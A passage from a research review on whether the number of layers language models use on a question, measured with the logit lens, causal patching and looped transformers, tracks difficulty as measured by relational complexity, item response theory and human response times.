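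A later experiment, reported in *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), tested the limit directly, which is stronger evidence than asking people what they can do. Participants had to interpret graphs of interactions, which are hard to break into smaller problems. Their accuracy and speed fell significantly between three-way and four-way interactions, and they did no better than chance on a five-way interaction. According to *Genetic Basis of a Cognitive Complexity Metric*, the limit rises with age, with most two-year-olds able to relate two variables, most five-year-olds three, and young adults four.

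Heath and Hayes (1998) questioned whether the evidence in the original article was representative, and whether parallel and serial processing are easy to tell apart. The second question matters for any comparison with depth because, if someone switches quickly between two pairs of variables, an observer may count one step with four variables instead of several smaller steps.

### Longer chains in pretrained models

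Curth and colleagues varied the length of the chain in their family stories, while each step still related three variables. They generated 100 test stories for each length from two to ten relations and ran the logit lens on 29 pretrained models with 117 million to 14 billion parameters.

In most of the smaller models, accuracy began to rise at the same layer for stories of every length. These models weren't very accurate on any of the stories, so there may have been little multi-step reasoning to detect. In Phi-4-Reasoning, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on shorter stories began to rise several layers earlier than on longer ones.

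The number of layers doesn't explain which models showed this difference. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers, more than any other model in the study, but it is not among the four that showed it. Qwen2.5-7B is among them, with 28 layers, the same number as Qwen2.5-1.5B. A model probably has to be good enough at the task before the depth of its computation reflects anything about the questions.

This partly contradicts the null results on standard benchmarks. Curth and colleagues suggest that the earlier studies defined difficulty too loosely and averaged over too many tokens to detect the effect. They also applied two of the older measurements, the size of each layer's contribution and its cosine similarity to the residual stream, to the family stories. In the pretrained models, the differences between short and long stories were small and inconsistent, so some of the disagreement comes from the measurements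 and not just the questions.

The result is still far from a difficulty rating, because it describes curves averaged over 100 stories in four of 29 models, and a benchmark would have to rank individual questions.

### An earlier start or a later finish

Causal patching revealed a difference that the logit lens can't detect. In longer stories, information about a relation left its original position at an earlier layer, especially if the relation was in the middle of the chain. On average, it also began to reach the final position at an earlier layer.

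A model can therefore use more layers on a long story by starting earlier, without finishing later. Suppose, for illustration, that a model combines the relations of a short story in layers 14 to 20 and those of a long story in layers 9 to 20. The settling layer is 20 for both, even though the model uses seven layers on the short story and 12 on the long one. If the rating were based on the settling layer, both stories would be rated equally hard.

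An earlier start doesn't prove that the model takes more steps, either. Longer stories contain more information to move, so a model might start moving it sooner without combining more relations in sequence.

The pattern also varied with the type of story and the model. When Curth and colleagues repeated the patching on stories with the full range of family relations instead of mostly siblings, information still left its original position earlier in longer stories, but it no longer reached the final position earlier. In the pretrained GPT-2 large, longer stories made the process finish later rather than start earlier. Anyone who wants to measure the depth used would therefore have to check both when the process starts and when it finishes.

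### The same stories after finetuning

Curth and colleagues then trained the GPT-2 and Pythia models on the task, using 1,000 stories that each model saw 20 times. They replaced the names with labels such as Person1, because the story generator reuses families and a model could otherwise memorise who is related to whom.

They compared two ways of training. Full finetuning can change every weight in the model. LoRA leaves the original weights alone and trains small additional matrices, in this case only in the attention parts of each layer. Both methods taught the models to solve new stories of the lengths they had trained on, but the models used their layers differently:

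| | LoRA | Full finetuning |
|---|---|---|
| Answer becomes readable later for longer chains | No | Yes, especially in larger models |
| Relations mix over more layers for longer chains | Yes | Yes, over a much larger part of the network |
| Accuracy on 11 to 15 relations | No loss | Falls |
| General language ability | Mostly kept | Lost |

Full finetuning severely damaged language ability. On Wikipedia text, the perplexity of GPT-2 large (roughly, the number of equally likely options for the next token) was 15.6 before training, 15.7 after LoRA and over 1,000 after full finetuning. LoRA did damage the smallest Pythia models.

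Full finetuning produced the clearest link between chain length and depth, but the resulting models could no longer do anything else. Curth and colleagues think ordinary models may need some layers for general language processing, such as assembling word pieces into words, which would leave fewer layers free to adapt to the length of a story.

They also suggest that the fully finetuned models failed on longer chains because a model that learns to spread ten relations over all its layers has no layers left for an eleventh. That is plausible, but overfitting to 1,000 stories could have the same effect. LoRA's success is also hard to interpret. The story generator allows only three generations, so stories with 11 to 15 relations contain more brothers and sisters and may offer shortcuts.

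Hop counts can overstate how many relations a model must combine when a story includes siblings. Adding a brother or sister to a chain usually leaves the answer unchanged, while adding a parent usually changes it. The finetuned models learned to attend less to sibling relations. In Juan's story, Jim is already Kenneth's grandson, and the two brothers that follow don't change the answer. A model that skips both needs to combine only three of the story's five relations.

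The finetuned models also began combining relations as soon as they appeared in the text, before the final sentence revealed which two people the question was about. Much of the computation therefore happens at earlier token positions, and a measurement only at the last token would miss it.

### Relational complexity and accuracy

Even with a fixed number of hops, some questions are much harder than others. *Benchmarking and Understanding Compositional Relational Reasoning of LLMs* (Ni, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) varied the kinds of relation in two-hop questions. In an easy version, a model reads that John has an apple and Mary has a dog, and has to say what Mary has. A harder version asks what kind of thing Mary has, which also requires knowing that a dog is an animal. Replacing both simple matches with relations like this and adding a negation brought accuracy below 40%, even for GPT-4.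 The study traced some of the attention heads involved, but did not test whether the harder versions used more layers.

*Evaluating Relational Reasoning in LLMs with REL* (2026) varies relational complexity directly, using REL, a benchmark of algebra, biology and chemistry problems. The paper tested Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5.2, which newer models have since replaced.

In the algebra problems, a model has to choose the missing number in a grid from eight options. When each number was the previous one plus a constant, the complexity was two, and accuracy was at least 91% even on grids with 30 rows and columns. In other grids, every row had the same numbers in a different order, so the paper counts their complexity as the length of a row. On the largest of these grids, Claude and Gemini did no better than guessing.

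Larger inputs sometimes helped, so input size wasn't the cause. In one three-dimensional puzzle, each number was the average of four others, whatever the puzzle's size. Accuracy rose from 56–64% on small inputs to 77–87% on large ones, probably because larger inputs contained more examples of the rule.

In the biology problems, models must identify which species share a genetic pattern that evolved independently in separate branches of a family tree. The paper defines relational complexity as the number of these species. Average accuracy fell from 35% with four species to 1% with 25. Complexity accounted for 24% to 44% of the explainable variation in each model's results, more than sequence length, prompt length or any other factor measured.

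This is good evidence that the number of related items predicts accuracy better than input size does, but weaker evidence that the models failed because they had to consider the items together. An answer counted as correct only if it named exactly the right species. If a model identified each species correctly 77% of the time, independently of the others, it would get all four right about 35% of the time and all 25 right about 0.1% of the time. More chances for error could therefore explain a decline at least as steep as the observed one, as they would in an exercise made of ten additions.

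Some of REL's complexity values also differ from those that Halford and colleagues would assign. One type of grid requires adding up a whole row, and REL counts every number in the row. A person would add them one at a time, with no more than three variables in any step. But REL allows this kind of reduction in chemistry. A solver can check whether many molecules have the same formula by comparing them two at a time, so the complexity is two for any number of molecules.

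The chemistry results also suggest that other sources of difficulty can matter more than complexity. Comparing formulas and finding the largest structure that several molecules share both have a complexity of two, but their average scores were 65.7% and 38.1%. Listing the missing members of a family of molecules has a higher complexity, and its score was 26.0%. The tasks used different scoring methods, so the scores are only roughly comparable.

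Raising the limit on written reasoning from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens improved accuracy by about 2% to 3% on two of the algebra tasks and made almost no difference in chemistry. The paper concludes that the models' problem is the number of items they have to relate rather than a lack of reasoning steps. But it measured only accuracy, so its results can't show how many layers the models used.

### No direct comparison with depth

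No published study seems to have tested whether models use more layers as relational complexity increases. The closest is by Kobrosly (2026), in *Relational Rank Geometry in Transformers*, who looked for signs of relations between three to six words in the internal states of Llama models. For each relation, Kobrosly tested whether the states of the words involved had a consistent orientation, similar to being left-handed or right-handed, compared with scrambled groups of words. The pattern was clearest at these layers:

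| Variables in the relation | Llama 8B | Llama 70B | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25 | 40 | 30 |
| 4 | 20 | 55 | 30 |
| 5 | 20 | 40 | 30 |
| 6 | 20 | 40 | 40 |

The layer where the pattern is clearest doesn't get steadily deeper in any of the models as the number of variables increases. This is weak evidence about how much depth the models use, because Kobrosly tested only some of the layers and chose the best of them afterwards, and a model may finish using the pattern at a different layer.

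There are theoretical reasons to expect only a weak relationship between the number of variables in a relation and the depth of computation. In the neural network model that Halford and colleagues describe, relating k variables takes about nᵏ⁺¹ units, where n is the length of the list of numbers that represents each variable. With lists of ten numbers, a relation between two variables needs 1,000 units and one between four variables needs 100,000. Extra variables make the network larger but don't lengthen the sequence of steps. They don't have to add depth to a threshold circuit either.

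A direct test would keep the number of steps and the length of the text fixed and change only how many variables one step has to combine. If the model used the same depth while its accuracy fell, a depth rating would miss this kind of difficulty.

### Training a model to take one step per layer

Chain length would be easier to relate to depth if models worked through a chain one link at a time. A researcher who tried to train small transformers to do this found that they usually learned a different method. The first task was a chain of signs, such as a = +1, b = −a, c = −b. The models learned it quickly, but counting the minus signs solves it, and a single layer can do that.

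The researcher then switched to combining the six rotations and reflections of a triangle. The order matters, since rotating a triangle and then reflecting it gives a different result from reflecting it first, so counting no longer works. A step-by-step method needs only a reusable table of 36 entries, while memorising every sequence of six of these moves takes 6⁶ = 46,656 entries.

Standard training, in which the model learns to predict every token, still didn't produce the step-by-step method. In a model with eight layers, the logit lens showed none of the intermediate results, and the answer began to appear at layer 3, too early for six consecutive steps. The researcher concluded that the model had memorised the large table. But the test looked only for the intermediate results of a step-by-step method, so the model could instead have merged the moves in parallel, which takes about three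 rounds.

Another eight-layer model did learn to work step by step. The researcher first trained it only on the final answer, with more weight on longer sequences, and added the other tokens later. The six results then appeared at layers 1, 1, 3, 4, 4 and 5. Erasing each internal state at the layer where the next step needed it ruined the model's accuracy, while erasing it after that layer made no difference. This training method worked only with some random starting weights. Models that used the same weights in every layer learned the step-by-step method more easily.

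The experiment was informal and used tiny models, so the training method may not work elsewhere. But although both models had eight layers and solved the same problems almost perfectly, one model's answers depended on a much longer sequence of steps than the other's. A model that always solves a six-step chain correctly doesn't necessarily use six layers to do it.

### Models that choose how often to loop

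In looped transformers that set their own number of loops, that number measures the depth of computation for each token, without a lens or patching. In *Understanding Dynamic Compute Allocation in Recurrent Transformers*, Moosa, Lohit and colleagues (2026) built a model called ANIRA to test whether the number of loops rises with the difficulty of a problem.

ANIRA has a few ordinary layers at the beginning and end, and a block in between that it can repeat. Training minimises this sum:

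loss = prediction error + γ · compute penalty

The penalty favours fewer loops, and γ sets its weight. The training gives the model no information about which problems are hard. One version, ANIRA-E, chooses the number of loops before it starts, and the other, ANIRA-O, decides after each loop whether to stop.

ANIRA-E and ANIRA-O trained on arithmetic expressions with 3 to 16 operations, and on graphs with 3 to 30 nodes where they had to find everything that a given node depends on. Both learned to loop more on harder problems, with the average number of loops rising with the number of operations and nodes. Accuracy was 94.3% on the arithmetic and 100% on the graphs. ANIRA-O needed fewer loops than ANIRA-E for the same performance.

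Within a text, the models also tended to use more loops on tokens that took more work to parse. Moosa and colleagues used an artificial language with a known grammar and counted the multiplications that a parsing program needed for each token. This count correlated with the expected number of loops at 0.645 for ANIRA-E and 0.490 for ANIRA-O. This is the clearest evidence so far that a model can use more depth when a problem requires more work.

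Yet looping more did not mean the model had learned a general method. The researchers also trained ANIRA on 23 standard computing tasks, such as sorting a list, using only some input sizes. The models generally used more loops on larger inputs, but their accuracy dropped sharply on sizes missing from the training data, even those that fell between two sizes in it. Loop counts would rank these inputs fairly well by difficulty but wouldn't predict which ones the model gets wrong.

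The number of loops may also depend on clues to a problem's difficulty rather than the work needed to solve it. On the graph problems, ANIRA-E's loop count depended mainly on how many links led out of a node, which is visible before any search begins. ANIRA-O's was more closely related to the progress of the search, such as how deep into the graph it had gone. Both versions solved the problems, but only ANIRA-O's loop count looks much like a count of the steps in an algorithm.

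As with the finetuned models in the family stories, ANIRA-E did some of its computation before the answer. On the arithmetic task, it used more loops in the question just after reading a large completed part of the expression. Counting loops only on the answer would miss these. The count also depends on γ, because a stronger penalty leads to fewer loops, so raw counts from models trained with different values of γ aren't comparable.

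The relationship disappeared in ordinary language. Moosa and colleagues added both stopping methods to a looped version of Llama, trained it further on mathematical text, and tested it on school mathematics questions with up to two extra clauses:

| Questions | ANIRA-E accuracy | ANIRA-E loops | ANIRA-O accuracy | ANIRA-O loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 45.7% | 6.1 | 43.7% | 4.1 |
| One extra clause | 24.1% | 6.0 | 23.0% | 4.1 |
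| Two extra clauses | 5.8% | 6.0 | 5.1% | 4.0 |

We can learn little from the questions with two extra clauses, because the model solved almost none of them. But a single extra clause cut accuracy almost in half without adding any loops. The loop counts are averaged over all the answer tokens, which could hide extra loops on a few of them. Even so, a rating based on this average would have been the same for all three sets of questions.

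## Internal depth and item response difficulty

A question's failure rate depends on which models answer it. If half of a group of models get a question wrong, the question might be hard or the group might be weak. Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, separates the two by estimating each question's difficulty and each model's ability together. This gives researchers a difficulty scale to compare with a depth rating.

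### Difficulty and ability on one scale

The simplest version, the Rasch model, gives each test-taker an ability θ and each question a difficulty b. The probability of a correct answer depends only on the difference between them:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

A model with an ability of 1 has a 0.73 probability of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0, and a 0.27 probability for a question of difficulty 2. When ability equals difficulty, the probability is 0.5.

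Researchers can't observe ability (θ) or difficulty (b) directly, so they search for the values that best fit a table of right and wrong answers. Adding 1 to every ability and every difficulty would leave all the probabilities unchanged, so the zero point is arbitrary. It usually lies near the average ability of the group.

If every model answers every question, the Rasch model ranks the questions in the same order as their failure rates. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) argues that difficulty should also depend on how capable the models that fail a question are. With a complete table, this takes a second number for each question, its discrimination a:

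P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Suppose two models with abilities of 0 and 2 answer a question of difficulty 1. If the question's discrimination is 0.5, their chances of answering correctly are 38% and 62%. If it is 2, their chances are 12% and 88%, so the question separates the models much better. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) uses both difficulty and discrimination to choose which questions to give a model.

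Multiple-choice tests often need a correction for guessing. With four options, random answers are right about 25% of the time, so the formula becomes 0.25 + 0.75 · P. The model with a 27% chance on the harder question would then have a 45% chance.

### What makes questions hard for models

In *What Makes Something Hard(er)?*, Cui, Debelak and colleagues (2026) fitted the Rasch model to the answers of up to 5,000 language models on three benchmarks. They showed easy and hard questions to another language model, asked it to explain the difference, and kept the explanations that best predicted the difficulty of other questions.

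Some of these explanations closely resemble depth. In GSM8K, problems whose intermediate results feed into later calculations were about 1.5 points harder than the rest. That difference would reduce a model's chance of success from 50% to 18%. In a set of logic puzzles, questions that required putting at least five things in order were about 1.4 points harder. These questions could involve more steps, or more things to relate at once. When the researchers edited questions to fit an explanation, the measured difficulty shifted in the expected direction, which is better evidence than a correlation alone.

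The largest effect on item difficulty in GSM8K came from errors in the official answers. Problems with these errors, only about 1% of the questions, were 3.7 points harder. This extra difficulty has nothing to do with reasoning, so a good depth rating should differ from item difficulty on these problems.

Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, found a much weaker connection between depth and difficulty. They used about 14 million answers from 1,000 open models to MMLU, a test with 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. They estimated reasoning depth by measuring the longest chain of linked reasoning terms, such as conditionals, in each question. A one-standard-deviation increase in this depth was associated with only about a 0.1-standard-deviation increase in difficulty. Nine measures of the text, including this one, together explained 3.6% of the variation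 in difficulty.

The wording of a question may be a poor guide to the reasoning it requires. But Paquin and Jain also argue that MMLU mostly tests factual recall, and a question about an obscure treaty can be very hard even if it requires only one step. Even a perfect measure of depth couldn't explain much of the difficulty on a benchmark like that.

They also found that guessing on multiple-choice questions can exaggerate how much more sensitive stronger models are to reasoning depth. Before correcting for guessing, they found a correlation of −0.77 between ability and sensitivity to depth, and stronger models seemed to lose much more accuracy than weaker ones as depth increased. But simulated data without any such effect gave a correlation of −0.90, because models already scoring close to chance have little accuracy left to lose. After the correction, they found only a small effect.

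### Separate scales for people and models

A difficulty of 1 on a scale fitted to people means the question is hard for those people. The same number on a scale fitted to models describes difficulty for a different group, and that scale has a different zero point and possibly a different order of questions.

*Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant, 2025) shows how far difficulty for people and difficulty for language models can diverge. On sentences like "The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat", with questions like who the student liked, people were right 32% of the time and GPT-5 98%. On sentences like "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", with questions like whether the man hunted the deer, people were right 13% of the time and GPT-5 only 32%. The comparison isn't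 quite fair, because people saw the words one at a time and couldn't go back.

Even so, the order of difficulty can be similar for people and models. The ranking of the seven sentence types by o4-mini's accuracy had a correlation of 0.93 with the human ranking, and larger models' rankings were generally closer to the human one than smaller models' were.

An early comparison of the two scales is *Predicting Human Psychometric Properties Using Computational Language Models* (Laverghetta, Nighojkar and colleagues, 2022). It fitted separate Rasch models to 27 people and 240 language models, of which 183 were transformers. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The transformer difficulties had these correlations with the human ones:

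| Type of question | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Word meaning | 0.88 |
| Quantifiers such as "all" and "some" | 0.61 |
| Logical connectives | 0.61 |
| World knowledge | 0.52 |
| Prepositional phrases | 0.48 |
| Richer logic, such as time and numbers | 0.16 |
| Negation | 0.08 |

Each correlation rests on about 15 questions, so the exact values are uncertain. Many of the 240 models were versions of the same few designs with different training, including some with no training. For negation, Laverghetta and colleagues suggest that people got so many questions right, over 90%, that their answers left little variation to compare with the models.

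More recent results on professional exams are weaker. In *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction*, Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026) gave 13 open models questions from a licensing exam for physician assistants and compared the results with Rasch difficulties from real candidates. Human difficulty had a correlation of at most 0.27 with whether a model answered correctly, and of up to 0.39 with the probability the model gave to the correct option.

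The entropy of the model's answer and the gap between its top two options did almost as well as that probability, and neither requires knowing the correct answer or looking at intermediate layers.

Models' internal states contain information about how hard people find a problem. Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, trained linear probes on 60 models. On problems from American mathematics competitions, the probes' predictions correlated with human difficulty labels at about 0.88. The probes were much worse at predicting difficulty estimated from language models' performance. But a probe may rely on topics or vocabulary typical of hard problems, so this result doesn't show that the models use more steps on those problems.

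### Prediction depth in image classifiers

The idea of rating difficulty by the layer where an answer settles comes from work on image classifiers. *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* (Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur, 2021) introduced prediction depth, a measure of how many layers a classifier needs before its final answer is effectively decided.

Image classifiers have no vocabulary for a logit lens to decode into, so the researchers used nearest neighbours. They recorded the network's internal state at each layer for every training image. For a new image, they found the 30 training images with the most similar states at that layer and took the most common label among them. The prediction depth is the first layer where this label matches the network's final answer and continues to match at every later layer.

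Suppose the network calls an image a bird, and the most common label among the image's neighbours at layers 1 to 5 is airplane, bird, airplane, bird and bird, respectively. The prediction depth is then 4. It can be 0 if the neighbours found by comparing raw pixels already give the final answer.

Baldock and colleagues tested three network designs on four datasets of small images. Prediction depth was related to several other signs of difficulty:

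- **Accuracy:** answers that settled early were more often correct.
- **Consistency:** if an answer settled early, copies of the network trained on slightly different data usually agreed on it.
- **Confidence:** the gap between the two highest logits was larger for answers that settled early. In one network, the correlation between this gap and prediction depth was −0.70.
- **Learning speed:** the networks usually learned images with a low prediction depth earlier in training.

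Prediction depths also correlated well between networks, especially between similar designs, so the measure reflects more than the quirks of one network.

An early answer could still be wrong. The network settled early on "airplane" for photographs of birds flying against a blue sky. In other cases, later layers replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. For 100 images chosen as extreme examples of one kind of ambiguity, the neighbours at layer 4 gave the correct label 98% of the time, while the full network did so 25% of the time.

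Baldock and colleagues also trained a network with a method that didn't reward confidence. The gap between its top logits was about 100,000 times smaller than with ordinary training, and images of the same class clustered only in the last layers. Both methods used the same images, so prediction depth can increase without any change in the task. The methods differed in other ways too, so confidence may not be the only cause.

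### What carried over to language models

The settling layer is essentially prediction depth measured with the logit lens instead of nearest neighbours. Some findings about prediction depth have carried over too. Belrose and colleagues found the link with learning speed in language models, and *When Does Depth Help?* found the link with clear separation between classes in models of tabular data. In four of the models that Curth and colleagues tested, correct answers emerged several layers earlier for short family stories than for long ones.

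The link with accuracy is less clear. Baldock and colleagues found that image classifiers are more often wrong when their answers settle late, but Chen and colleagues found the opposite in written solutions. The results are compatible because Baldock and colleagues compared different images, while many of the solutions that Chen and colleagues compared were attempts at the same question.

The biggest difference is that in a family story, a late answer could indicate more reasoning steps as well as ambiguity. Recognising a bird doesn't involve a chain of facts, so a late answer there mostly indicates an ambiguous picture. Baldock and colleagues expected their results to extend to other tasks, but left testing this for later work.

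### Depth measured in the task

Researchers can also measure depth in the task itself, which avoids the problems of decoding internal states. The resulting measure is closer to the depth a problem requires than to the depth a model uses.

Huang and colleagues defined depth for agents that work through text commands as the fewest turns that are enough to complete the task, whatever the agent finds in the files, versions and settings that the instructions leave open. An agent that knew everything in advance could put all its commands into one script, so depth comes from what the agent has to find out along the way, such as an unfamiliar error message.

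The study tested two models with limits from 1 to 80 turns and used the lower of the two depth estimates. It measured work by the number of lines in a reference solution. Finally, it compared depth with other models' success rates using a rank partial correlation. This method ranks the tasks by depth, work and success rate, removes the part of the depth and success-rate rankings that work can predict, and correlates what remains.

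Across 105 tasks that people had written or reviewed, deeper tasks had lower success rates even after accounting for work, with a correlation of −0.31. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, one of the two benchmarks in this set, the correlation was −0.49. The number of turns a model took without a limit had a correlation of only +0.06 with success rate after accounting for depth. Tasks were clearly harder only if they were deep and also required a lot of work.

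A correlation of −0.31 corresponds to about 10% of the remaining variation in rank, so depth is one cause of difficulty among several. The estimate may also exaggerate the link, because models that complete a task only some of the time may fail under a small limit by chance, which makes the task look deeper than it is. Tasks that no model solved, which are probably the hardest, have no depth estimate.

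Guruprasad, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments*, could calculate the length of a task exactly. They gave three models mazes with keys, doors, switches and gates, and used an exhaustive search to find the fewest actions that lead to the goal. The models solved only 6 of 150 attempts, so the researchers measured how much of the remaining distance each attempt had covered. They then checked how much of the variation in progress they could explain with one property of the maze and the identity of the model:

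| Property of the maze | All mazes | Mazes of 45 actions or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest solution | 17.1% | 1.2% |
| Number of gates | 12.2% | 25.5% |
| Number of switches | 10.4% | 24.7% |

Across the full range of mazes, the length of the shortest solution was the best predictor. Among the shorter mazes, it predicted almost nothing, and gates and switches were much better predictors. Guruprasad and colleagues explain that progress is near zero on very long mazes whatever else they contain, which makes length look important. A benchmark designer could get either result by choosing which mazes to include.

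The switches were hard because the models didn't work out what they were for. In 38 of the 105 attempts at mazes with a switch and gate, a model stood on a working switch, where a single action would have opened the gate, but no model solved any of these mazes. The format of the maze also mattered. In preliminary tests, the models solved 27 of 45 attempts with a text description alongside the picture but only 5 of 45 without it, even though the shortest solutions were the same.

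Depth also predicts difficulty in questions about long documents. Qin, Barker and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Context Length*, define reasoning depth as the longest chain of dependent steps from the evidence to the answer. To say which of two films came out first, a model can look up both years in parallel and then compare them, so the depth is two. Across 6,550 questions, moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of depth within a task reduced scores by 1.6 percentage points, after accounting for document length, how much evidence a question needs, and how widely that evidence is scattered.

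The effect is small, but errors in the depth values may have weakened it. Two language models worked out the chain of steps for each question, and their depth values matched only 65.6% of the time. Depth measured from the task isn't objective if someone first has to decide what the steps are.

None of these three studies examined a model's internals. The results support the idea that tasks requiring deeper computation are harder, but they don't show that measuring a model's layers would add anything to difficulty ratings.

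### Difficulty scales built from the same models

No published study of language models seems to have compared the settling layer or circuit depth of individual questions with their item response difficulty. The closest result is the null result of Csordás and colleagues on MATH, whose difficulty levels are not item response estimates.

A direct test of whether depth tracks difficulty could easily mislead if researchers estimate difficulty from a group of models and then measure depth in one of them. When that model gives two answers nearly equal probability, it will often choose the wrong one, which raises the estimated difficulty. Its answer will also tend to settle late. Depth and difficulty would then correlate even if every question required the same number of steps.

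The problem gets worse if researchers estimate difficulty from probabilities. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes using the probability a model gives to the correct option instead of scoring its answer as right or wrong. This extracts more information from a small number of models, but difficulty and settling layer then both come from the same final probabilities.

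Leaving the measured model out of the group used to estimate difficulty helps only if its relatives are left out too. Paquin and Jain's 1,000 models covered only 50 combinations of model family and size. Their difficulty estimates from two random halves of the group had a correlation of 0.992. This suggests that random error was small, but both halves contained models from the same families, so both estimates could reflect the same weaknesses.

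Huang and colleagues had the same problem with one set of tasks, because one of the two models they normally used to estimate depth was also among the models whose success rates they wanted to predict. They therefore estimated depth from the other model alone and got a correlation of −0.29, close to the result on the older tasks.

Human difficulty avoids this kind of circularity, but it is a different scale from difficulty for models. A depth rating could predict difficulty for models well and still have little relation to difficulty for students. A direct test therefore needs measures of both.

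### A study that would settle it

The test would need two sets of questions. One could consist of family stories with two to ten relations, with irrelevant sentences added to make all the texts the same length, so that the number of steps varies but length doesn't. To hold confidence constant too, the researchers could pair stories for which the model is equally confident in its answer.

The other set should contain real exam questions that many people have answered. *MCQ Difficulty Prediction via Modeling Learner Heterogeneity Using Data-Driven Cognitive Profiling* (2026) estimated difficulty and discrimination for 900 multiple-choice mathematics questions from a dataset with 4,918 students. *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs* (2026) uses Brazil's national school-leaving exam, which has official item parameters. These parameters apply to the Portuguese text, and translation might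 change them. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) looks for questions that are unusually hard in one language for models of a given ability.

With multiple-choice questions, researchers can avoid formatting tokens by comparing only the option letters at each layer. They would also have to shuffle the options, in case a model is biased toward one of the letters.

Answers from some model families would set the difficulty scale, and depth would be measured in others. All the models would have to answer in a single pass, because written reasoning might make a hard question easy. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* found 12 models of varied ability sufficient for its purposes, but rating individual questions takes more models. With one answer from each of N models, the standard error of a Rasch difficulty is at least 2/√N. For 12 models, that minimum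 is 0.58, which is large compared with the 1.5-point gap that Cui and colleagues found for multistep problems. For 100 independent models, it is 0.2. Asking the same model repeatedly doesn't solve this, because the answers don't come from independent test-takers.

The analysis could start with a simple formula:

difficulty = β₀ + β₁ · length + β₂ · confidence + β₃ · depth

Researchers would fit the statistical model to some of the questions, with and without the depth term, and compare the errors on the rest. Depth is useful only if including it reduces the errors. *The Depth of a Prediction* (2026) used a similar design to test whether the layer at which a language model's prediction of a word settles helps explain how long people take to read that word. It compared depth with the model's final prediction and with the best single layer. The benefit of the depth measure disappeared when the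 layers were shuffled, so their order mattered. Shuffling the layers would also work as a check here.

About 780 questions give an 80% chance of detecting a partial correlation of 0.1, so the 900 mathematics questions would be enough to detect even a small effect. Causal patching on a sample of them could then show whether late answers depend on more steps.

The relationship between depth and difficulty might not be linear. A model could settle on an answer early for easy questions because it knows the answer, and early for very hard ones because it guesses. The hardest questions would then have the same depth as the easiest, and a linear formula could miss a real effect among the questions in between. Analysing correct and incorrect answers separately would help.

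Controlling for confidence could also remove part of the effect that the study is looking for, because a model may be unsure of its answer when a question needs more steps than the model can take. The researchers should report results with and without the control. If depth predicts difficulty only without the control, output probabilities would work just as well for a benchmark, although depth might still help explain why the model is unsure.

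## Internal depth and human response and reading times

People usually take longer over harder questions, even when they get them right. Response times can therefore reveal differences in difficulty that accuracy can't, among questions that everyone answers correctly. If internal depth reflects difficulty in general, a model should need more layers for the questions that slow people down. Researchers have tested this mainly on quick tasks, such as naming a capital city or reading a single word.

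### Tempting wrong answers

The capital of Illinois is Springfield, but Chicago is much larger and comes to mind more easily. Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025), in *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, asked whether language models also favour the tempting answer in early layers and the right one in later layers. They compared questions such as whether the capital of Illinois is Springfield or Chicago with ones where the wrong answer isn't tempting, such as whether the capital of France is Paris or Marseille.

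The study covered 18 language models, with 124 million to 405 billion parameters, and two image models. It used six types of task:

| Task | Example with a tempting wrong answer | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling capitals | Illinois: Springfield, not Chicago | Typed the answer |
| Recognising capitals | The same, with both cities shown | Pressed one of two keys |
| Sorting animals | A whale is a mammal, not a fish | Moved a mouse to the category |
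| Gender and jobs | A carpenter who is somebody's grandmother is a woman | No human data |
| Judging arguments | A valid argument with an unbelievable conclusion | Chose valid or invalid |
| Recognising objects | None (distorted pictures) | Chose from 16 categories |

For the text tasks, the researchers used the logit lens to compare the two answers at every layer:

Δ = log p(correct answer) − log p(wrong answer)

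A positive Δ means that the correct answer is ahead. From these values they calculated two measures. "Change of mind" is the strongest lead that the wrong answer has at any layer, minus whatever lead it still has at the end. If m is the lowest Δ at any layer, the formula is:

change of mind = min(0, final Δ) − m if m is negative, and 0 otherwise

"Time to decision" is the layer at which the model starts to favour the correct answer consistently, or the total number of layers if the wrong answer is still ahead at the end. The paper's printed formula takes the maximum of the layers from which the correct answer stays ahead. When the correct answer wins, this maximum is always the last layer, so the formula would give every question the same value. The verbal definition requires the minimum, and the reported values do vary, so the maximum is probably a misprint.

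Here are three invented examples for a model with five layers:

| Question | Δ at layers 1 to 5 | Change of mind | Time to decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, correct at the end | −0.5, −2, −1, 0.5, 1.5 | 2 | 4 |
| Illinois, wrong at the end | −0.5, −2, −1, −1, −0.5 | 1.5 | 5 |
| France | 0.5, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0 | 1 |

In the second example, the model favours Chicago throughout, yet its change of mind is 1.5 because Chicago's lead shrinks. Its time to decision is the highest possible, so a high time to decision can mean either a late answer or a wrong one. Both measures also need an answer key and a particular wrong answer for comparison, unlike the settling layer.

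Both measures were generally higher for questions with a tempting wrong answer, but change of mind did not follow this pattern for the gender questions or the arguments. Results also varied with model size. On questions about capitals with a tempting wrong city, the smallest GPT-2 on average favoured the wrong city throughout, and Llama 3.1 405B favoured the right one throughout. OLMo-2 13B, a mid-sized model, favoured the wrong city in the middle layers and the right one at the end. A question can therefore show no sign of conflict in a small or a large model because the model favours the same answer throughout, whether wrong or right.

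### Predicting what people do

Hu and colleagues then tested whether changes across layers help predict human behaviour. They looked at accuracy, response time and finer signs of hesitation, such as how often people pressed backspace or how far the mouse strayed towards the wrong category.

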